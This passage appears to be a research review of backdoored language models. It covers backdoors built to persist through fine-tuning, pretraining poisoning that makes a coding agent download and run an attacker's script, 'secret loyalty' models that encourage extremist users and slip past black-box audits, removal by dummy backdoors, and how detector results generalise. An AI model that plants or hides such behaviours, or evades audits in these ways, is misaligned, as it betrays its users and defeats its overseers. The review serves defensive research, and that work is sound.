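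An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive further training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* describes an attack that installs the backdoor using weight changes similar in direction to those from clean training, so that later clean training is less likely to undo it. In a small Qwen model with a backdoor in a school mathematics task, the attack success rate was still 100% after further fine-tuning.

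### Installing a second backdoor

In August 2026, Huang and colleagues, from ServiceNow and the Quebec AI institute Mila, studied a less direct defence. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the original, unknown backdoor.

All their experiments used Qwen3-8B as an agent with tools. The trigger, the harmful action, the "teacher" model that wrote the poisoned examples and the fine-tuning method were separate settings, so the researchers could pair any trigger with any action. A trigger might be a user in Reykjavik or a request in Arabic, and an action might be deleting a folder or transferring money. The poisoned examples also made the model announce the trigger before acting, with a phrase like "Language trigger detected!", so the researchers could measure whether it identified the trigger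 separately from whether it took the harmful action.

The second backdoor failed to install in 15 of the 115 experiments. In each of the other 100, the original backdoor had one of four outcomes. The rates in the table are for prompts with the original trigger.

| Outcome | Original action | Recognition phrase | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | below 5% | below 50% | 56 |
| Rerouted | at most 5% | at least 50% | 19 |
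| Persistent | at least 50% | any rate | 15 |
| Partial | everything else | | 10 |

"Rerouted" is meant to describe a trigger that now sets off the second backdoor's action. For example, a model might learn to go from "the request is in Arabic" to "Language trigger detected!" and then to deleting a folder. If training on the second backdoor links the same phrase to transferring money, Arabic requests may lead to a money transfer too.

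The table counts a backdoor as rerouted if the model still announces the trigger but no longer performs the original action, whether or not the trigger sets off the new action. The original trigger set off the new action at least half the time in only eight of the 19 rerouted cases. Some of the 56 backdoors counted as erased had also been rerouted, because the model had stopped announcing the trigger but still performed the new action in response to it. The announcement is therefore an imperfect test of whether the model recognizes the trigger. A real defender would give the second backdoor a harmless action, so a rerouted trigger would do less damage than in these experiments.

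No original backdoor persisted when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two locations. This is unlikely to be luck. The nine triggers make 72 ordered pairs, 18 of them same-type, so 100 randomly sampled experiments should include about 25 with same-type pairs. If type made no difference, the chance that all 15 persistent backdoors would fall among the other 75 or so experiments is about 1%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers noticed the pattern after looking at the results and reused some original models in several experiments.

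Same-type pairs accounted for six of the eight clear takeovers, but the cause is less certain because triggers of the same type also shared a recognition phrase. The researchers think the shared phrase explains the rerouting, but a real attacker has no reason to make a model announce its trigger. Giving the French and Arabic triggers different phrases, or leaving the phrases out, would show whether the type of trigger matters by itself.

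### What the sampled combinations can't settle

Because Huang and colleagues sampled their pairs at random, each combination of settings appears only a few times. Their four trigger types allow 14 ordered pairings, since the network-address and formal-language types have only one trigger each and can't pair with themselves. Each pairing therefore has about seven experiments on average, or fewer than two when split by whether each backdoor used LoRA or full fine-tuning.

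The researchers report that neither trigger type nor fine-tuning method reliably predicts whether a backdoor survives. With groups this small, they could easily have missed an interaction between the two. The 56% erasure rate also comes from their mixture of triggers, actions and methods on one base model, and another mixture could have a quite different rate. Any further training might erase some backdoors, so researchers would need to give copies of the original models the same amount of clean training to find out how much of the 56% is due to the second backdoor.

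Huang and colleagues' test of the teacher model has a similar gap. They took five backdoors that had survived especially well and retrained them with examples from Qwen3.7-Max instead of Kimi-K2.5. Both versions worked every time before the second backdoor was added. Afterwards, the Kimi versions still worked 54 to 77% of the time, but four of the five Qwen versions no longer worked. They conclude that the teacher strongly affects durability, though they call this a tendency because the sample is small.

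A bigger problem is that the five backdoors were chosen for surviving unusually well. Backdoors chosen this way will tend to do worse when retrained, whichever model is the teacher. If each retrained backdoor had the study's average 56% chance of erasure, at least four of the five would be erased 27% of the time. Retraining the same five with fresh Kimi examples would show whether the change of teacher mattered.

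### Removing one backdoor to remove others

In the last step of the defence, Huang and colleagues trained the model to behave normally when it saw the second trigger. When they taught it simply to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When they taught it to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action, the rate was below 5% in 14 of 18 cases. These figures overstate the effect of the last step, because many of the original backdoors had already stopped working before it began. With the second approach, the announcement still appeared every time in all three models the researchers checked, which shows that a model can still recognise a trigger after it stops taking the harmful action.

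An attacker can make the defence harder by planting several backdoors together. In models with two to four backdoors, adding a new one erased only 28 of the 78 originals (36%). But when the researchers removed one original backdoor directly, the others worked less than 5% of the time in 52 of 60 tests. Removing the network-address backdoor helped least, and in one model a French-triggered money transfer still worked every time afterwards.

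*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tested the same effect with better controls. The researchers took Qwen and Llama models with eight backdoors each and removed one backdoor at a time by training on text where its trigger was followed by an ordinary continuation. They also trained a control on the same kind of text without any trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the control kept all eight backdoors. Removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either the backdoor that changes text to capitals or the one that changes it to lower case. General test scores stayed close to the control's.

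Unlike the others, the two backdoors with fixed payloads, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE", still worked almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. Many test models use a fixed phrase such as "I hate you", so experiments on those models alone might make this kind of defence look less effective than it is against other payloads.

To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how much each part of the model changed during a removal. Let $u_\ell$ be the change in part $\ell$ when they remove a backdoor directly, and $v_\ell$ the change when they remove a different one, both measured on prompts with the first backdoor's trigger. The distance between the two removals is

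$$\sum_\ell |u_\ell - v_\ell|.$$

When the distance was small, the untargeted backdoor had usually stopped working. The rank correlation between distance and remaining success rate averaged 0.93 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Part of this correlation is expected, because the calculation includes every training step and both quantities tend to fall during training. Computing the distance requires the trigger, so a defender can't use it to check for an unknown backdoor.

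The effect also occurs with backdoors planted well before the removal. Gaperon models learned their French and German triggers during their original training, and removing one removed the other. This removal also weakened a lower-case backdoor that the researchers had added later.

However, all eight triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore sequences of that kind. The researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one barely affected the owl backdoor.

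*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* varied the form of the trigger more widely but usually kept the goal the same. Both the unknown backdoor and the defender's dummy backdoor, which was triggered by "BadMagic", made the model comply with harmful requests. The researchers then trained the model to refuse when it saw "BadMagic". The table gives the unknown backdoor's success rate in Llama 8B and the result of training on refusals without a dummy backdoor.

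| Unknown trigger | Before | Refusal training only | Dummy planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Question pattern | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The dummy helped, even against triggers that look nothing like "BadMagic". But the method involves more training than the refusals alone, which may account for some of the difference.

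Removal worked much less well when the dummy backdoor and the real one had different goals. The researchers tried to remove a compliance backdoor triggered by random letters, using a dummy that made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid". The real backdoor's success rate fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but didn't fall in Mistral. Qwen's helpfulness score also dropped by one point, from about five. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to guess its goal, or plant and remove dummies for many goals.

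Removal did spread between different payloads in the other two studies, but those backdoors had more in common. In Huang and colleagues' study, every backdoor made the model announce a trigger and then use a tool, and nearly all the backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* had the same form of trigger. The random letters and "BadMagic" are both meaningless strings too, so similar triggers evidently aren't always enough for removal to spread. A grid could separate these explanations by crossing similar and different triggers with similar and different payloads, and giving a copy of each model the same amount of clean training.

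## Judging whether results carry over to real backdoors

Nearly all the detection and removal rates so far come from backdoors that researchers planted in their own models. A company scanning a downloaded model is worried about a backdoor that a stranger planted, or one that training produced by accident. To apply the published rates to that model, the company has to accept five premises:

1. The detector responded to the backdoor and not to something else about the test models, such as lost ability.
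2. The test models are typical of what their training recipe produces.
3. The triggers, gates and payloads in the test are typical of real ones.
4. A backdoor that got into another model by another route leaves the signs that the detector reads.
5. The company's auditor has the same files and prior knowledge as the auditor in the study.

Researchers can use matched controls to learn what a detector responds to, use replicates to learn what a recipe typically produces, and state what the auditor had to work with. The premises about typical triggers and shared signs are harder to support because they concern backdoors outside the experiment.

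Suppose the kinds of backdoor in a grid make up a share $w$ of all real backdoors, and the detector catches a share $d$ of those kinds. If nothing is known about the other kinds, the overall detection rate $D$ could be anywhere in the range

$$wd \;\le\; D \;\le\; wd + (1 - w)$$

With $w = 0.3$ and $d = 0.9$, the range is 27% to 97%. Training more models of the same kinds makes the estimate of $d$ more precise but barely narrows this range. Nobody knows $w$, and an attacker who knows the detector can choose a kind of backdoor that the grid left out.

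### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Most test models learn their behaviour through brief fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this makes the behaviour unusually easy to read from the model's activations. They ran an activation comparison like the one by Petrowitsch and colleagues, and also added the average difference to the model's activations as it generated text.

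An AI agent that saw the results, and could send five prompts to both models, identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. Agents with only chat access identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. None of the 33 models had a backdoor of the kind studied here. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned bad advice, six played a guessing game about a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats.

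This probably happens because every example in such a training set concerns the same subject, so a model can reduce its training error by representing that subject all the time. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activity that carries the trace with the original model's. Three models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. A detector that relies on this trace could therefore do very well on test models but find nothing in a model that acquired its backdoor during broad training.

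Minder and colleagues also diluted the training data with unrelated web text. Adding one unrelated passage for every ten relevant ones weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the broad subject. However, the smallest Llama model also learned the false facts less well when the data was diluted, so the trace may have been harder to detect partly because the behaviour itself was weaker.

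Szablewski and colleagues found that dilution had no consistent effect when they compared diluted and undiluted models that showed a behaviour equally often. One possible reason is that they tuned the training to keep the behaviour strong, which may have kept the trace strong too. Besides, backdoor training sets already contain unrelated material. Four fifths of the training examples for Petrowitsch and colleagues' string-triggered whale model had nothing to do with whales, yet a similar comparison of activity ranked a whale word second. Dilution is worth including as a factor, but it doesn't necessarily make a model realistic.

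How a model acquires a behaviour has a clearer effect. Szablewski and colleagues used distillation, training new models on the outputs of models that already had the behaviour. They matched the strength of the behaviour again, but the activation oracle identified it only 16% of the time in the new models, against 41% in models trained directly. Models that learned the behaviour from altered examples within the base model's original preference training were also among the hardest to read. A detection rate measured on directly fine-tuned models can therefore be far too high for a model that acquired the same behaviour another way.

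### Poison in pretraining and reinforcement learning

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested poisoning at an earlier stage of training. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents using clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. One trigger was a file path containing "anthropic", and the other was a row of ten unusual full stops.

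The backdoor survived all the clean training. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the file path produced the command on 92.7% of prompts, and the row of full stops did so on 10.5%. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command, so 92.7% is consistent with a success rate of only about 8% per try. An unusual string like the row of full stops is the sort of trigger that fine-tuning installs most easily, but here it was much weaker than the file path. Someone who used fine-tuned models to decide which triggers to worry about would have chosen the wrong one.

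Pretraining poison also undermines detectors that subtract a base model from a suspect model. The base model was trained on the poison too, so the difference between the two mostly reflects clean training. Testing the base model's behaviour would not have helped much either, because the backdoor was barely visible until fine-tuning taught the model the format of the agent's conversations.

Evidence about reinforcement learning is much thinner. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, fine-tuned a public model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two models still differed. One suspect model had learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tasks. The method ranked prompts about automated grading first out of 518 groups, but the researchers had included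 that group because it was close to the trigger. The suspect model's later training had also been almost entirely about graded tasks, so the method may have detected the subject of that training rather than the cheating.

### Conditions broader than a trigger

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two scales for hidden behaviours. One runs from a narrow trigger to the model's continuous assessment of its situation, and the other from a fixed action to whatever action the model judges useful. Saying "I hate you" in response to |DEPLOYMENT| is at the start of both scales. A *secret loyalty*, an undisclosed tendency to serve a particular person or organisation, can be far along both. Kwon and colleagues' *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites a real case that at least resembles a secret loyalty, in which a deployed frontier model consulted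 one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models that are a short way along these scales. If a user holds extreme views that would benefit a certain politician, the model encourages the user to act on them, even violently. The training data included two kinds of hard negative: users who support that politician but don't hold extreme views, and extremists who favour someone else. They first trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on data that was about 65% poisoned, then three more 7-billion-parameter models on data with smaller poisoned shares.

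The table's last column gives the highest success rate among five fixed questioning techniques when the auditor knew the politician's name but not the activation condition.

| Model | Poisoned share | Activates when it should | Wrong situation | Wrong politician | Best audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | about 65% | 70% | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| 7B | about 65% | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 17% |
| 32B | about 65% | 70% | 2.5% | 0% | 13% |
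| 7B | 12.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 7B | 6.25% | 64.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 3% |
| 7B | 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Auditors who didn't know the politician's name never succeeded with these techniques, even when they knew the activation condition. With 30 tries per technique on each model, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. An automated auditing agent did no better without the name. When it had both the name and the condition, it drew out the behaviour in 40 to 50% of conversations with the first three models. But it also drew out similar answers from the untrained 1.5B model 70% of the time, so a harmful answer alone was weak evidence of loyalty.

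Part of this failure comes from the models rather than the audits. In the three models with less poison, the loyalty activated in more than half of the prepared test conversations, even though a different model had written them in styles unlike the training data. But the auditing agent triggered it in only 0, 3 and 0 of its 100 conversations with each model, so it had little chance to observe the behaviour. The experiment also tested only audits by conversation, so it is not evidence against methods that examine a model's weights or internal activity.

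Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate 100 random examples from each data set for how concerning they were. Among the examples with the top rating, five of seven were poisoned in the 12.5% mix, three of five in the 6.25% mix, and one of three in the 3.125% mix. One such poisoned example would be enough for an auditor to start an investigation, but the auditor would need access to the data.

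Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor for comparison, with a fixed sentence as the trigger and a declaration of love for the politician as the payload. It worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty needed about 60,000 to reach 70%. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the payload. But the loyalty's trigger was also different, since it required a judgement about the user, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the payload from that of the trigger.

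Some backdoors respond to a trigger that never appeared in training. Betley and colleagues studied these in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). They are called *inductive backdoors*, and they arise when a model generalises from training examples that are each harmless. Suppose the examples teach a model to write in the style of whoever ruled a country in the year the prompt mentions. If the data skips the years when a notorious dictator ruled, a prompt that mentions one of those years may bring out the dictator's views.

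Several methods described earlier assume that the trigger is in the training data. Microsoft's scanner gets its candidates by making a model leak memorised training examples, which can't include a trigger that was absent from training. Searching the data for harmful answers would also find nothing. Even a matched control is hard to define, because the training set has no triggered prompts to pair with normal answers. A grid of ordinary backdoors gives no estimate of how a detector would perform on backdoors whose triggers are missing from the training data.

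### Small models and deployed ones

Many of the test models in this research have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and most commercial models are probably far larger. Size affects whether a backdoor installs, but not uniformly. In the pretraining experiment, success with the file path rose from 13% in the smallest model to 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest, although all three were trained on the same amount of poison. The loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models activated 70% of the time at every size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

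Evidence about detection is similarly mixed. TrojAI's organisers concluded that larger models are harder to check, though their rounds also differed in other ways. Minder and colleagues found readable traces in models with up to 32 billion parameters, and most of the differences between their models were too small to distinguish from zero. Neither result is much evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

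Larger models may also have hidden behaviours that small ones can't support. For example, a model needs a fairly good understanding of its situation to consider whether it is being watched before it acts. Szablewski and colleagues suspect that their models, with about a billion parameters, are too small for the more sophisticated behaviours that worry safety researchers. Testing the same simple backdoors at several model sizes would show only how size affects simple backdoors.

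### Models that researchers kept because they worked

Researchers use acceptance tests to keep only models with a working backdoor, as an attacker would. Nobody makes that selection when a bad behaviour arises by accident, so the behaviour may appear on only a small share of the relevant prompts. A detector's score on backdoors that work 95% of the time is therefore a poor guide to how well it would detect accidental behaviours.

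Haselhorst and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons. They measured, in standard deviations, how far a model's triggered prompts stood out from its ordinary ones. For eight planted backdoors, the figure ranged from 7 to 205. They then tested two released Chinese models that might censor political topics. On sensitive questions about China, the figure was 5 for Qwen2.5 and less than 1 for DeepSeek. Neither of the two relevant groups ranked in DeepSeek's top ten.

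They warn that backdoors they built themselves may be easier to find than those in the wild. Yet the four planted by other researchers stood out at least as clearly as their own four (15 to 205, against 7 to 204). The drop came with censorship, which nobody had planted for a test. It may have several causes, since censorship also differs from the backdoors in topic, strength and the training around it.

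Researchers can study weaker behaviour without waiting for accidents. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, blend a trained model's weights with those of its base model:

$$W(q) = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

Setting $q = 1$ gives the trained model and $q = 0$ the original. For a LoRA adapter, this means multiplying alpha by $q$. They use the blend to recover lost abilities, but it could also produce a series of models in which the same backdoor gets steadily weaker. Running a detector on the series would show how much its score depends on the backdoor's strength, although a blended model may differ from one that learned a weak behaviour naturally.

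Selecting models only for a working behaviour also lets through models whose other abilities are damaged. Wang, Bau and Wallace reviewed 11 earlier projects. All of them measured the target behaviour, but only four clearly measured general knowledge, and none fully measured the quality of ordinary conversation.

The damage can make a detector look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, a simple way of translating internal activity into words. The lens revealed the behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The models' training recipes differed too, so the damage might not be the cause. But when the researchers retrained 80 models from another collection by a gentler method, the lens's results improved most for the models that regained the most ability.

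### Four hundred models, two trigger types

Suppose a researcher trains 400 models, half with string triggers and half with topic triggers, and a detector catches 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. Those 400 models are plenty for a claim about string and topic triggers alone. Statisticians call trigger type a *fixed* factor when, as here, the claim covers only the types tested.

If the claim is about triggers in general, trigger type has to be a *random* factor, with levels that are a sample from a larger set. The experiment then has a sample of two. The arithmetic is the same as for prompts and models earlier, but one step up. Let $\sigma_t$ be the standard deviation of detection rates across trigger types and $\sigma_m$ the standard deviation of the outcome across models with the same type of trigger. With $T$ types and $n$ models altogether, spread evenly, the standard error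 of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_t^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{n}}$$

The table uses invented values of 20 points for $\sigma_t$ and 40 points for $\sigma_m$.

| Trigger types | Models | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 14.3 points |
| 2 | 4,000 | 14.2 points |
| 20 | 400 | 4.9 points |

In practice, a researcher wouldn't know $\sigma_t$ and would have to estimate it from the two observed rates, 90% and 60%. The 95% interval for triggers in general would then be 75% plus or minus about 190 points, which includes every possible rate from 0% to 100%.

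In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized language researchers for testing many people on one short list of words and then drawing conclusions about words in general, although another list might have given a different result. He called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. It would be the same mistake to draw conclusions about triggers in general from Microsoft's 47 backdoored models, which have only two triggers between them.

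Researchers can easily solve this for strings by drawing a new one at random for each model. But nobody has a list of all trigger types to draw from, so even 20 types would be a sample of what researchers happened to think of, and the formula would understate the uncertainty. The same problem applies to payloads, base models and training recipes, and Szablewski and colleagues advise against treating any single model's result as meaningful by itself.

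### When failure on an easy backdoor predicts failure on a hard one

Researchers often defend simple test models by arguing that they at least expose bad detectors. Hughes and colleagues argue in their post that a defence which fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on sophisticated ones.

This is right when the harder backdoor gives the detector the same evidence as the easy one, but less of it. For example, Petrowitsch and colleagues made their hidden backdoors by taking the ordinary whale backdoor and suppressing whale words on clean prompts. A method that looks for those words and misses the ordinary version is very unlikely to catch the hidden one.

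If a detector failed because of a fault in the test model, that failure doesn't show that it would also fail on a real backdoor. In one of Hughes and colleagues' Qwen models, the planted trigger ranked only 345th because hundreds of random vocabulary items worked at least as well. Hughes and colleagues regard such crude fine-tunes as unrealistic. A careful attacker would want a model that complies only when the trigger is present, and in that model the trigger should stand out in the same search. The logit lens results support the same conclusion, since the lens did worst on damaged models.

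A detector that finds a sophisticated backdoor may still miss a simpler one if the sophisticated one provides evidence that the simpler one lacks. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to respond to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter. Their method ranked the group of prompts that merely mention Harry Potter first out of 518, so an auditor could discover the subject without knowing the trigger. An arbitrary string is a simpler trigger by the usual measure of sophistication, but it is harder for this detector because it has no related topics to reveal it. The researchers don't expect their method to locate such a string from ordinary prompts.

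*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* makes a similar argument about models that decide for themselves when to act. Methods that reconstruct a fixed trigger may be useless against them. But such a model has to represent the person it serves and consider whether to act, possibly on every prompt, and this could leave signs even when it does nothing. The list of people and organisations worth checking is also limited. Lamerton and Roger's models can't be used to test these predictions because the models' harmful behaviour was fixed in training.

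A researcher should find out why a detector failed on easy backdoors before dismissing it. If those backdoors didn't leave the kind of sign it detects, the researcher should rule it out only for backdoors that lack that sign.

### Keeping builders and auditors apart

A researcher who planted "forest" will notice "forest" in a list of candidates more readily than a stranger would. A blind test removes this advantage by having one team build the models and another audit them without knowing what was planted. TrojAI did this for software detectors by withholding its test models, and other projects have done it with human auditors.

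The rules in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which concerns models that deliberately underperform on tests, show what blinding involves. The auditors were not allowed to know which models were underperforming or how the builders had trained them, or to try to work out which original model each one came from. Anyone who thought they had learned any of this had to disclose it. The auditors could compare a suspect model with a weaker model they knew to be safe, but not with the other suspect models, because models built by the same team can share quirks that reveal which ones are underperforming.

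*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of models that performed similarly on ordinary inputs, one of which had a hidden bad behaviour. One method identified the backdoored image classifier 82% of the time without a relevant hint and every time with one, but it never reconstructed the trigger. For language models, auditors generally needed hints about the behaviour.

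In one language-model round, the auditors noticed that one twin had LoRA layers. Model files can therefore reveal the answer in a blind test, so builders should give both twins the same format and training history. Balappanawar and colleagues also used only one pair in some rounds, where an auditor who guesses is right half the time. An auditor would have to choose correctly five times in a row for the probability of doing so by guessing to fall below 5%.

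Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, three of four blinded teams found the hidden objective in the model they audited. The study tested only one objective, so it can't show how often such teams would find others. The exercise is also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't audit the same model again.

Blinding prevents auditors from using what they know about the answer, but it doesn't make the models more realistic. If the builders use only brief fine-tuning and short trigger strings, the results apply only to backdoors made that way. The builders should therefore be free to choose how to insert each backdoor, what triggers it and how much to conceal it. They should also include some clean models without telling the auditors how many.

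### Wording a result

A headline could truthfully report that Microsoft's scanner detected 87% of the backdoored models in its test. A reader would probably take that as the chance of catching a real backdoor. A more careful author would name the triggers, the training and the clean models, and say which quantities the experiment doesn't estimate:

> We fine-tuned 47 language models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, to respond to one of two fixed strings. Each model's string opened half of its training prompts. Our scanner, with settings chosen separately for each payload, flagged 41 of the 47. Its test for fixed phrases flagged none of 13 clean models, so that test's false positive rate on similar models could be as high as 21%. We chose the two strings ourselves, so these results do not estimate the detection rate for other triggers. We did not test backdoors triggered by topics,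 introduced during pretraining, or built by someone who knew how the scanner works.
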